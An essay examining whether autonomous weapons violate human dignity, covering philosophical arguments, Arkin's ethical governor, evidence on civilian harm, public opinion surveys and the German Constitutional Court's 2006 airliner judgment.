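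In war, however, most people never had a chance to plead for mercy. Heyns admits that a person under attack often has no real chance of appealing to anyone, but he relies on the hope of doing so, which he says "has so far not been completely excluded". It was excluded for the victims of mines and night-time barrages. The soldier whom the pilot kills in the opening example doesn't know that the drone is there, so he can't plead or hope for anything. At most, the pilot might notice something about him and hold fire. In his case, the argument from mercy becomes the same as Heyns's second test, which is whether anyone was in a position to find the attack lawful but unwarranted.

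A soldier who can hope for mercy from human enemies may also fear that they will torment him, and a machine gives him no reason for that fear. According to the United Nations report, humans bring "a capacity for depravity" to war but can also rise above the minimum standards, while a machine built to meet the minimum never will. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the hope of mercy should apparently count for more towards dignity than freedom from cruelty, which is much closer to what most people mean by dignity. Amoroso and colleagues, who oppose autonomous weapons, would drop both considerations. They reply to the weapons' supporters that if machines are free from anger and vengefulness, they are equally free from empathy and compassion, and that it is misleading to describe weapons in such terms at all.

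### Killing must express respect between persons

In "War and Massacre" (1972), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that to respect a person while trying to kill him, an attacker must still treat him as someone with his own point of view, and the hostile act must express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". A soldier who fires at an enemy gunner is responding to the fact that the gunner is fighting, whereas one who kills the gunner's children to break his morale merely uses them.

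The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), applies the idea to autonomous weapons. His starting point is an argument that he thinks lies behind much of the public's unease:

1. Even in war, a killer must stand in a relationship between persons with those he kills, and must acknowledge what makes them legitimate targets.
2. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, nobody stands in this relationship with the victim.
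3. So the attack fails to respect the victim's humanity.

Sparrow then raises doubts about his own second premise, which treats the robot as the killer. One could equally call the robot a tool with which an officer kills, and the relationship would then hold between the officer and the victim. Like an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, one who sends a cruise missile to a set of coordinates doesn't know whom she is killing. Mines and roadside bombs also leave the victim undecided when they are laid, since they kill whoever sets them off. If these weapons allow a relationship of respect, autonomous weapons can too.

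Sparrow sees one way to save the premise. The more the weapons' advocates praise their ability to make complex decisions without human input, the harder it is to regard them as mere tools that pass on an officer's intention. If the machine has enough agency, it comes between the killer and the victim and also creates a responsibility gap. But Sparrow concedes that at least some of the weapons then in early development would have no agency. The cheap drones that now recognise vehicles or soldiers near the front in Ukraine probably still have none. So the argument applies best to machines that plan and choose for themselves, and rather poorly to the crude ones that armies can afford in large numbers.

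Sparrow's second argument accepts that the officer is the killer and asks what her choice of weapon expresses:

1. Respect for the humanity of enemies limits the means by which anyone may kill them.
2. What counts as respectful depends partly on shared social understandings.
3. Most people feel that sending a robot to kill shows deep disrespect for human life.
4. So an officer who uses an autonomous weapon treats her enemies with disrespect, even if she has no such intention.

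His best evidence for the first two steps is the treatment of corpses. Soldiers who mutilate a dead enemy cause him no suffering, yet almost everyone regards this as a war crime. What counts as mutilation varies between societies and periods, but the duty to respect the dead varies much less. The example also weakens a popular objection, which Rosert and Sauer sum up as "when you are dead, you are dead". If people can wrong a man after his death without affecting him at all, it isn't absurd to say that the manner of his death can wrong him too.

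Defenders of autonomous weapons point out that the victim's death would be identical whether the same Hellfire missile came from an autonomous drone, a piloted one or a crewed helicopter. Sparrow answers that they can't treat the robot as only an officer's means of killing while judging only the missile, because the robot is then part of the means she chose.

That answer is fair, but the third step makes the argument fragile. Rosert and Sauer cite surveys in which 55 percent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71 percent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to artificial intelligence. Dahlmann and Dickow, who are on the same side, warn that such polls generally don't represent the world's population, and that they often contain leading questions and reflect media campaigns. Respondents may also have been thinking of malfunctions, in which case their answers are not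 evidence about respect.

Attitudes change, too. Some British naval officers once despised the submarine as an underhand weapon, but their successors command fleets of them. If armies use autonomous weapons for twenty years and the public gets used to them, Sparrow's third step may become false, and the disrespect would disappear along with the revulsion. He admits that his case is "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty. He may be right, since states have often banned things because people found them repugnant. But by an attack on human dignity, Maas seemed to mean a wrong that would remain even if people stopped minding it.

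### A machine cannot kill for the right reasons

The American philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a further argument in 2015. Strawser was no enemy of military robots. Five years earlier he had argued that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones where these protect their own soldiers. The three authors start by assuming, for the sake of argument, that a machine's choices could be indistinguishable from those of a morally excellent human. They reason like this:

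1. It matters morally whether someone who kills does so for the right reasons, and not only whether the killing is permissible.
2. To act for a reason, one needs a mind that can recognise something as a reason.
3. Machines have no such minds, so they cannot kill for the right reasons.
4. So their decisions to kill are morally deficient in at least one respect, however good the results.

They illustrate the first step with a soldier who is a sociopath. He doesn't care about the people he harms and joins the army because he wants to kill, but he obeys every rule and attacks only legitimate targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him into battle, even if his record were as good as a conscientious soldier's. The example suits the question because the two soldiers kill the same people and differ only in their motives.

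However, a machine differs from the sociopath in having no reasons for killing, rather than bad ones. Part of the unease about him surely comes from the pleasure he takes in killing, or from the suspicion that he will eventually break the rules, and neither applies to a machine that performs as stipulated. A closer human parallel would be a soldier who kills while sleepwalking and happens to hit only lawful targets. That is also disturbing, but mainly because nobody is in charge of him. If an officer had aimed the sleepwalker at an enemy position for good military reasons, the reasons for the killing would be hers. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon can likewise have the right reasons, unless the weapon makes decisions about matters she never considered.

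It is also hard to call this a violation of the victim's dignity. The sociopath's motives are a serious fault in him, but it is less clear that they wrong the enemy soldier, whom he kills lawfully, quickly and in the same way as his comrade would have. In Amoroso and colleagues' terms, the argument concerns the killer's duties more than the victim's rights. It may still be a good reason to avoid the weapons, though it is offered only as a deficiency in one respect, which other considerations could presumably outweigh.

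Several writers also object that autonomous weapons harm the side that uses them. Heyns argues that these weapons injure the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because part of human dignity is the ability to make moral choices and answer for them. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), hold that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse. Rosert and Sauer fear that a society in which no soldier carries the burden of killing will lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. As evidence that this burden does some good, Heyns's United Nations report cites the leaders who made the central military decisions in the world wars and afterwards resolved to found the United Nations.

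These worries are serious, but they are mostly predictions about how armies and societies will change, and they could turn out to be false. They would also apply to any technology that makes killing feel like office work, including piloted drones. And if the trouble with the second soldier's death in the opening example is that it coarsens the people who caused it, the objection is not about what was done to him.

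### Is "dignity" the right word?

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that opponents of autonomous weapons stretch the concept of dignity too far, and Dederer finds his rebuttal convincing. In clear violations of dignity, such as torture, slavery and humiliation, someone degrades a person, who usually experiences the degradation. A soldier who dies instantly in a lawful attack has no such experience. If "against human dignity" means little more than "deeply repugnant", the phrase makes an objection more emphatic but gives no further reason for it.

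Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who favours a ban, reviews the debate in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018). Her survey shows that the word "dignity" has been used to cover many different objections. Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar she discusses, draws on Immanuel Kant to argue that the weapons violate dignity in several ways: they endanger their targets while their users stay safe, which denies the equality of persons; some of their missiles burn people to death; and their constant presence can cause psychological harm to civilians. But all of these objections apply equally to piloted drones, and most also apply to bombers.

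Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Because dignity is also an ambiguous concept, she advises opponents to use it alongside arguments about humanitarian law and global security, rather than on its own.

Rosert and Sauer have a decent answer to the charge that dignity is too vague a concept. Humanitarian law already depends on vague terms, such as "proportionality", "unnecessary suffering" and even "civilian", and nobody proposes to abandon those. The comparison is imperfect because lawyers have argued about proportionality for decades and can point to attacks that plainly violate it, whereas nobody can yet point to a killing by machine that both sides would recognise as a violation of dignity. But a concept can be applied correctly while its definition is disputed, as when people condemned slavery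 as degrading without an agreed definition of dignity.

Sharkey's other point, that autonomous weapons are not unique, damages the campaign against them more than it damages the dignity argument. If mines and blind bombardment share the feature that makes killing by machine wrong, one can conclude either that killing by machine is acceptable or that mines and blind bombardment were always worse than people admitted. Sparrow notices that the comparison may make people more uncomfortable with the familiar weapons. The United Nations report takes the second view of mines, listing the absence of human moral judgement among the reasons states banned them. An opponent of autonomous weapons can consistently condemn all of these practices, but can't present the wrong as new to artificial intelligence.

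### The version that survives best

The most defensible argument comes from Heyns's second test, with some support from Nagel. The law permits killing enemy soldiers but never requires it, so each attack needs a reason beyond being legal. To respect the people under attack as persons, someone who has a fair idea of who is there and what is happening must judge that killing them is warranted now. If nobody does, the attacker treats their deaths as something that may happen whenever a sensor finds a match. That comes close to treating them as objects, no matter how accurate the sensor is.

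This version doesn't depend on whether machines have minds, on what the public feels, or on the slim chance that a pilot will relent. It also answers the objection that whoever deploys the weapon makes the decision. That is often true, and then there is no violation. Each case depends on whether the person who deployed the weapon made a judgement that still fitted the situation when the weapon struck.

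It clearly covers an autonomous drone that searches a wide area for days and attacks any soldier it finds, with nobody watching. It also covers minefields and some practices that need no advanced technology, such as the scheduled American artillery fire on tracks and crossroads in Vietnam, whether or not anyone had seen an enemy there. It does not cover a warship's gun that shoots down missiles, or a drone that follows a soldier whom a pilot marked seconds earlier. The reported test near Chasiv Yar is close to the line, because people apparently chose the stretch of front for a single flight, which makes it more like a barrage than a minefield.

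The argument from judgement supports different limits from those most campaigners want. Article 36 and the ICRC treat weapons that target people as a special category. But on this argument, a machine that roams for two days looking for tanks wrongs the crews it kills, while a machine that an officer sends against soldiers in a trench she is watching may wrong nobody. Anyone who wants to ban every weapon that targets people needs another reason, such as the danger of mistakes or Sparrow's appeal to public revulsion.

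The argument also doesn't show how serious the wrong is. Heyns's report calls the objection "an overriding consideration", which means that if it is sound, no benefit could justify the weapons. But failing to give a person due consideration isn't necessarily the worst thing one can do to him, and the law already tolerates a good deal of such failure in artillery fire. The second soldier in the opening example was wronged if the drone had been searching for targets on its own since the day before. If an officer had launched it a minute before the strike at a position she was watching, it is hard to see what complaint he would have that the first soldier would not.

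## Would the objection hold if machines killed fewer civilians?

In the example of the two missiles, the pilot and the machine were equally good at sparing civilians. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, believes that machines could eventually be better at it. If he is right, an army that keeps its pilots for the sake of dignity will kill civilians whom a machine would have spared.

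### Arkin's case for the machine

In his 2009 book on governing lethal robots, Arkin starts from how soldiers behave. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted to hitting civilians or damaging their property without need, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect.

Arkin thinks robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, mainly because they have no drive to preserve themselves. When a car speeds towards a checkpoint, a soldier who waits to find out whether it carries a bomb may die, so he is tempted to shoot early. A robot can wait, and the army risks only equipment. A robot also feels no fear, anger or wish for revenge, and it can carry more kinds of sensors than a person and combine their readings faster.

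Unlike a human crew, a robot does not panic and see what it expects to see. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter. They reported that it was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed it climbing, and they shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The argument about self-preservation is the best of these, but it is a stronger case for replacing infantry with robots than for replacing piloted drones, because a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away can also wait without risking their own life.

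Arkin did not want to rely on good sensors alone. He and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon that would carry it out, and it works in four steps:

1. It collects what the sensors and the mission data indicate about the target and its surroundings.
2. It checks the proposed attack against a list of prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the army's own rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
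3. It checks whether the mission's orders positively require force against this target. If they don't, it blocks the attack, so holding fire is the default.
4. It estimates the civilian harm from different munitions and aiming points and compares it with the target's military importance. It then picks an acceptable option or, if there is none, blocks the attack.

The team tested the governor in computer simulations. One recreated a 2006 incident in which an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and officers held fire because their rules protected cemeteries. The governor blocked the attack too. Another part of the design served as a stand-in for guilt, progressively disabling the robot's weapons if an attack did more damage than predicted.

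The governor applies its rules only to the descriptions it receives. If the recognition software labels a farmer with a spade as a fighter, shooting him breaks none of the encoded rules. Someone also has to supply the number for a target's military importance. The researchers supplied these kinds of facts in the simulations, but establishing them in a real village is most of the problem. The governor enforces only the law and the orders, so it cannot determine whether a lawful attack is worth making.

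Arkin supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons, under which states would not field them until they could show that the weapons obeyed humanitarian law at least as well as soldiers. He thought a ban was premature because it would give up the chance of saving civilians before anyone knew whether the technology worked. He imagined robots working beside soldiers on narrow tasks, such as clearing a building, rather than replacing them. Heyns also called for a moratorium in 2013, although he thought that dignity might rule the weapons out altogether.

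### What the evidence measures

Much of the argument that machines would be more accurate is still prediction. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was favourable to autonomous weapons, but its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* claims only that better target recognition has the "potential to reduce cases of target misidentification".

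The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance in Ukraine had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. That is a large military gain, and fewer stray drones may mean fewer accidents. But a drone counts as successful if it hits what the pilot marked, even if the pilot marked the wrong person, so the figures do not show whether fewer civilians died.

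Machines have killed people by mistake even in the sky, where recognition is easiest. In 2003 an American Patriot battery, which can engage missiles almost automatically, misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite several such errors by the Patriot in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. The Patriot itself made the mistake, whereas on the Vincennes people misread correct data from the computer. These two incidents don't show whether human or machine errors are more common.

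A fair test would compare autonomous and human attacks of the same kind, in similar places, with independent investigators counting the dead. For human attacks, there is a rough figure. Data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism suggest that about one in eight people killed by American drones was a civilian, according to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka. No comparable figure seems to exist for autonomous attacks on people. After the reported test near Chasiv Yar, the operators checked the results themselves, without independent investigators.

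Fewer civilian deaths per strike may also not mean fewer deaths overall, because the number of strikes can rise. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions reports that AI-enabled target selection let the United States hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time in 2026, and that civilians were among the casualties. That software selected targets and was not an autonomous weapon, but autonomous weapons could also increase the number of strikes. If an army halves the civilian deaths per strike but carries out three times as many strikes, it kills 50% more civilians. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that governments may also go to war more often, because replacing soldiers with these weapons makes war politically easier.

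### Can dignity be weighed against lives?

Suppose nevertheless that Arkin's machine arrives. In one campaign, piloted drones would kill 1,000 enemy soldiers and 150 civilians, which is close to the American record. Autonomous drones would kill the same number of soldiers but only 100 civilians. (The figures are invented.)

If dignity is absolute, the army must use the pilots even though 50 more civilians will die, and it would have to do so even if the difference were 5,000. Heyns's phrase "an overriding consideration" suggests this view. Many philosophers who believe in strict moral limits find such results intolerable and allow exceptions when the harm would be catastrophic, but they then have to say roughly how much harm counts as catastrophic.

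If dignity can be weighed against lives, the result depends on how bad the indignity is. Let *w* be the wrong that killing by machine adds to each death, as a fraction of the badness of a death. The autonomous drones kill 1,100 people and save 50, so they are the better choice if 1,100*w* is less than 50, that is, if *w* is below 1/22. Someone who thinks the manner of death hardly matters should therefore accept the drones, but someone who thinks it adds a tenth to the wrong should reject them.

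Even if dignity can be weighed against lives, a good enough machine isn't necessarily preferable, though people often say it is. A perfect machine would kill the 1,000 soldiers and no civilians, saving 150 lives. Anyone who sets *w* above 0.15 would still reject it, even without holding that dignity is absolute. The machine can save only the civilians whom humans would have killed, and in this campaign they are few compared with the soldiers. In a city where human troops kill as many civilians as fighters, a perfect machine would be preferable unless the indignity were as bad as death.

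The calculation also counts every killing by machine as undignified. If a killing is undignified only when nobody has judged that the attack is warranted, many of the 1,100 deaths should not be counted that way, and the comparison is more favourable to the machine.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that civilians killed by error have dignity too. An army that turns down a safer weapon knows that more civilians will die, though it doesn't know which ones. It would be hard to tell their families that the civilians died so that humans rather than machines could kill enemy soldiers. Arkin has suggested that there might be a moral duty to use autonomous weapons if they spared more civilians.

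An absolutist will answer that the duty to respect dignity limits what one may do to people, and does not require anyone to maximise respect for dignity overall. States forbid torture even when it might reveal where a bomb is hidden, because the duty not to torture is not a duty to minimise deaths. On this view, a pilot who kills a civilian by honest mistake has done something terrible but has not treated the civilian as an object. German constitutional law is similarly strict about weighing lives against each other.

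The distinction between the two duties is sound, but it doesn't show that killing by machine belongs with torture. A torturer degrades someone he could have left alone. The enemy soldiers die in either case and only the manner of their deaths differs, so the civilians would die for a much smaller benefit than freedom from torture. A closer precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare, even to clear a cellar that they would otherwise clear with grenades. States accepted this rule although it can lead to more deaths in a particular case. But they did so largely because they feared that tear gas would lead to the use of deadlier gases, so they were still trying to save lives in the long run.

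Opponents can also refuse to choose between dignity and fewer civilian deaths, since the promised accuracy is only a forecast. That is a good reason not to field the weapons now, and Arkin agrees. But it does not settle whether the objection would hold if the weapons did kill fewer civilians, and it will weaken if the software improves.

A better reply is that the accuracy need not require autonomy. Engineers could fit Arkin's governor, which is designed to block attacks, to a piloted drone, where it would stop some of the pilot's mistakes while leaving him to decide whether to fire. They could also fit better sensors. The choice between dignity and civilian lives would then arise only when a person cannot take part, because the link is jammed or there is no time. Those cases may become common, but they are narrower than Arkin's argument suggests.

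### What people say they oppose

Campaigners often cite polls to show that the public shares their moral objection. In three surveys, the polling company Ipsos used the same question to ask how people felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". Opposition was 56 percent in January 2017 and 61 percent in late 2018, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019). Germans were more opposed than average in 2018, with 72 percent against and 14 percent in favour. In a separate poll, reported in Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019), 69 percent of Germans wanted their government to work for an international ban.

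The third survey covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries in the winter of 2020–21, and 61 percent were again opposed. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) also reports the opponents' concerns, of which they could choose several. Sixty-six percent said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, 53 percent chose lack of accountability, and 42 percent chose technical failures.

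The survey is only weak evidence that most opponents object on principle, because the campaign against the weapons commissioned it and the most popular answer restates the objection without explaining it. Someone who thinks machines shouldn't kill because they make mistakes could also have chosen that answer.

The newest large study is less encouraging for the campaigners. Ipsos interviewed 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries for Jungherr and colleagues between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), with 4 as the midpoint. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives average answers in four of the countries.

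| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country. Germans still rated it slightly above the midpoint on average, after agreeing almost unanimously with a principle that seems to forbid it. The wording may explain some of this, since a "defence system" sounds protective and "enemy units" might be empty vehicles. Missing answers may also matter, as about a quarter of the German respondents gave no rating. Some people may sincerely hold the principle but set it aside when they imagine an enemy at the border. In Germany,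 as in Finland, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more favourable to military AI.

Jungherr and colleagues also tested which attitudes went with support. Principled opposition was associated with lower support for the autonomous defence system (−0.17 on a standardised scale where 0 means no association), while belief in the general benefits of AI was associated with higher support (0.74). Across all six uses together, the association with principled opposition was almost zero.

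The German results from 2018 and 2026 are based on different questions, so they don't prove that Germans have changed their minds. The 2026 study also didn't include a question about what respondents would think if the machine were safer for civilians.

### When the machine is the safer option

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 Americans a question close to this one. Respondents read about a United Nations-mandated operation against the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria, in which a commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village. The commander can send either a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot picks the target, or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly varied what they told respondents about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

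When given no information about risk, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing it doubled, which implies that about 13 percent chose it. When the piloted drone was modestly more likely to hit civilians, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies about 60 percent. Making the autonomous drone much safer increased that share little, and about a third still chose the piloted one.

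The equal-risk group faced nearly the same choice as in the example of the two missiles, and about seven in eight preferred the human. They must have had some reason other than the stated risk to civilians, which supports the view that the objection is more than a fear of malfunctions. But about half of all respondents abandoned that preference as soon as it would have meant more civilian deaths. Most of those respondents apparently weigh whatever they dislike about the machine against civilian lives, and give it little weight.

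The remaining third is harder to interpret. They may be absolutists, since a bigger advantage for the machine barely changed their views. They may also have disbelieved the numbers. In a separate survey of 300 Americans who received no risk figures, respondents put the chance of misidentification at about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. Psychologists have also found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors.

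A month later, the researchers asked 836 of the participants three questions about dignity, including whether a fully automatic execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Those more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the link weakened when the piloted drone was riskier. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 41 percent thought killing by the autonomous drone was less ethical, while 71 percent saw no difference in dignity. Evidently, many people who find autonomous killing less ethical don't see it as a greater violation of dignity.

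Accountability also mattered less than the Ipsos polls suggest. Most respondents in the survey of 1,037 thought it harder to hold anyone responsible for an autonomous drone's mistakes. But in the main experiment, telling people that officers would be held responsible for unlawful deaths did not make them significantly more willing to use such a drone.

Americans choosing a weapon to use against terrorists may not be typical. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, with either a terrorist group or an aggressive state as the enemy. According to the summary in Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Support was higher in China than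 elsewhere. So there is little sign that Germans are unusually unwilling to weigh the risk to civilians.

People also care about protecting their own side. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61 percent supported autonomous weapons that protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Support was 41 percent when the weapons were offensive and no more effective. The same review cites a poll that asked people to imagine being the target. Sixty percent said they would rather be attacked by a remotely operated weapon than by an autonomous one.

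These findings cannot settle whether killing by machine is wrong. Majorities have approved of terrible things in war, and a respondent who gives up a principle to save civilians may have reasoned well or may have given it little thought. Participants in the 2022 experiment were also choosing on behalf of Nigerian villagers, who were not consulted.

The results matter for arguments that rely on public feeling. Sparrow's claim that sending a robot to kill expresses disrespect depends on people seeing it that way, and most of the Americans surveyed saw no difference in dignity between the two drones. His argument would probably hold in peacetime but weaken once an army could show that its machines killed fewer civilians. Heyns's argument does not depend on what people feel, so the polls can neither refute nor support it. Campaigners who cite the 61 percent as evidence of a deep moral conviction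 can expect their opponents to cite the 60 percent who chose the safer drone.

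## Does killing by machine violate the German constitution?

Under German constitutional law, saving 50 civilians could not outweigh the indignity of 1,100 deaths by machine. Article 1(1) of the Basic Law declares human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Other basic rights can be limited. Article 2(2) lets parliament restrict the right to life by statute, which is why German police officers may sometimes shoot a hostage-taker, but Article 1(1) allows no such restriction. Because no benefit to others can justify a violation of dignity, lawyers argue about whether a violation occurred.

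Parliament cannot remove this protection either. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3), the "eternity clause", forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1. The drafters remembered March 1933, when more than two-thirds of the Reichstag's voting members let Hitler's government make laws on its own. So if killing by machine violates Article 1(1), German soldiers may not do it even if the whole parliament votes for it and the country is losing a defensive war. Maas's phrase "the heart of our constitution" fairly describes the legal rank of dignity, but it is much less clear whether autonomous weapons violate dignity.

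### The object formula

The word "inviolable" establishes how strong the protection is but doesn't define a violation. The German lawyer Günter Dürig supplied a test in the 1950s, known as the object formula, which Dederer traces to Dürig's 1958 commentary on the Basic Law. According to Dürig, the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity.

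Dürig was adapting Immanuel Kant, who wrote in 1785 that one must treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. Kant also argued that a thing with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas a person has dignity and no equivalent.

The word "merely" matters because states often use people as means, such as when they summon witnesses, tax workers or conscript soldiers. The Federal Constitutional Court, Germany's highest court on such questions, has often relied on the formula, but Dederer notes that it has also played down how much the formula explains. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, the court remarked that people are often objects of the law simply because they have to obey it. It therefore asks whether the treatment calls into question, in principle, a person's status as a subject.

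Dürig's phrase "replaceable quantity" describes rather well how a target profile treats people, since anyone who matches the profile can be a target. But an order to attack every enemy soldier on a hill also treats those soldiers as interchangeable, even when no computer is involved. Koch, in *Human Dignity and "Autonomous" Robotics*, raises the further difficulty that dignity, for Kant, is not an empirical characteristic. Nobody can detect a violation by measuring what happened to the victim. Judges have to interpret how the state treated that person, and the German court did this most fully in a case about a hijacked airliner.

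### The airliner judgment

In January 2003 an armed man in a stolen light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He was confused and acting alone, and he landed safely. With this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in 2005. Its section 14(3) let the air force shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances indicated that someone meant to use it to kill people and shooting it down was the only way to prevent this. Only the defence minister, or the minister's deputy in the government, could give the order.

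Four lawyers, a patent attorney and a flight captain challenged the law, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006). They flew often, so they might one day be on a plane shot down under it. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* declared section 14(3) void for two reasons. The constitution, as the court then read it, did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons to deal with a disaster inside Germany. The law also violated the right to life together with human dignity.

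The court first considered the passengers and crew. Hijackers already control them, and they can neither escape the missile nor influence the decision to fire it. The court reasoned that if the state shoots down the plane, it treats them as objects of its rescue operation, because it kills them "as a means to save others". The state alone decides whether they live, although they are victims whom it ought to protect.

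Strictly speaking, the passengers' deaths are a side effect rather than a means, because shooting down the plane would protect the people on the ground just as well if it carried no passengers. The court evidently thought that the state can treat people as objects even when it has no use for their deaths, simply by disposing of helpless people's lives. This broader reading helps Maas's argument, since an autonomous weapon doesn't use its victims for anything either.

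The judges then considered what the minister would know. The pilots' association Vereinigung Cockpit told them that interceptors can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that people can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on board could change within seconds, while the people deciding on the ground relied on an error-prone chain of messages. The court found it inconceivable that a statute could authorise the deliberate killing of innocent people in a hopeless position, "especially when such uncertainties exist". The word "especially" suggests that uncertainty makes the violation worse, but that the law would have failed even without it.

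The government's side had several replies available, and the court rejected nearly all of them:

- Passengers don't consent to a shootdown by boarding a plane. The court called that idea "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- It makes no difference that they may have only minutes to live, because dignity does not depend on how long a life will last. The state often can't be sure that they are doomed, either.
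- They have not become part of the weapon. To regard them that way is to treat them as parts of a thing.
- The state must protect the people on the ground, but only by means that the constitution allows.

On this reasoning, the result would be the same with 100 people on the plane and 10,000 in the stadium below. The court left open whether citizens might have to sacrifice their lives if an attack aimed to destroy the state itself. The judges didn't need to decide that question for a hijacking, which doesn't threaten the state's existence, but they might need to in a war.

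If only the attackers are on board, shooting down the plane is compatible with their dignity. The state respects them as subjects when it holds them responsible for what they chose to do, and they can save themselves at any time by giving up the plan. The court even let them bear the risk of a mistake, because a pilot who is wrongly suspected can respond to a warning shot by turning away or landing. The provision was still void in this case because of the problem with military weapons.

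The judgment has an important limit, because the court described the shootdowns it condemned as military operations "outside of a state of war".

### A gunner, a farmer and a sleeping conscript

Suppose a German autonomous drone attacks an enemy machine-gunner who is firing at German troops. The gunner resembles the hijacker in the ways that mattered to the court, because the state is responding to what he is doing and he can end the danger to himself by surrendering. Unlike the hijacker, he isn't a criminal, since the law of war entitles him to fight, but that hardly makes him an object. Nothing in the court's reasoning about attackers depends on whether a pilot or a computer releases the missile.

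It matters whether the gunner can surrender. The state could fire on the hijackers partly because they had the chance to prevent it by showing that they were harmless. A drone that can't recognise surrender denies the gunner that chance, but a better drone might recognise it.

In the next case, the drone mistakes a farmer's spade for a rifle and kills him. His position is much closer to that of the hijacked passengers, because he is innocent and helpless, and he doesn't know he has to prove he is harmless. The court made hijackers bear the risk of error because they had set events in motion, which the farmer has not done.

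The farmer's case still differs from the airliner's, because Section 14(3) allowed the state to kill people it knew were innocent, while whoever launched the drone didn't want to kill farmers and may not have known this one was there. A mistake can be careless, and unlawful, without treating the victim as an object. The farmer's case becomes more like the airliner's if the commander knows that about half of the people the drone flags will be civilians, as in the invented area with 200 fighters among 10,000 people. She can't say which civilians will die, but she has accepted that many innocent people will be killed on the basis of uncertain data. The same is true of a commander who relies on equally inaccurate sentries.

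The hardest case is a conscript asleep in a barracks or retreating along a road with his unit. He is neither wounded nor surrendering, so humanitarian law lets the enemy attack him. The court's account of attackers doesn't fit him well. He isn't attacking anyone, he may be serving against his will, and he can't avert the strike while he sleeps. He looks more like a passenger, whose life the state takes to make other people safer.

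If that comparison is right, however, a pilot or an artillery crew violates his dignity just as much as a drone does. Armies could hardly fight if they could not attack sleeping or retreating soldiers. If the judgment applied unchanged to war, it would therefore forbid Germany much of ordinary warfare as well as autonomous weapons.

### What the judgment leaves out

The judgment supports Maas less directly than his reference to the constitution suggests. Section 14(3) reserved the decision for a cabinet minister, who would have known that innocent people were on board and would have had to answer for their deaths. Humans would have controlled the weapon about as closely as a weapon can be controlled, yet the court still found a violation. When it allowed the state to kill attackers, it did not rely on the fact that a human being would give the order. The judgment therefore implies that a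 human decision does not guarantee respect for dignity, but the court had no occasion to consider whether such a decision is necessary for it.

Maas's conclusion needs an additional premise, which is the second step in this argument:

1. Article 1(1) forbids the German state to treat anyone as a mere object, in war as well as in peace.
2. The state treats a person as a mere object if it kills him without any human being having judged that an attack on him, or on the group he is with, is warranted.
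3. Some autonomous weapons kill people in this way.
4. So the German state may not use them in this way.

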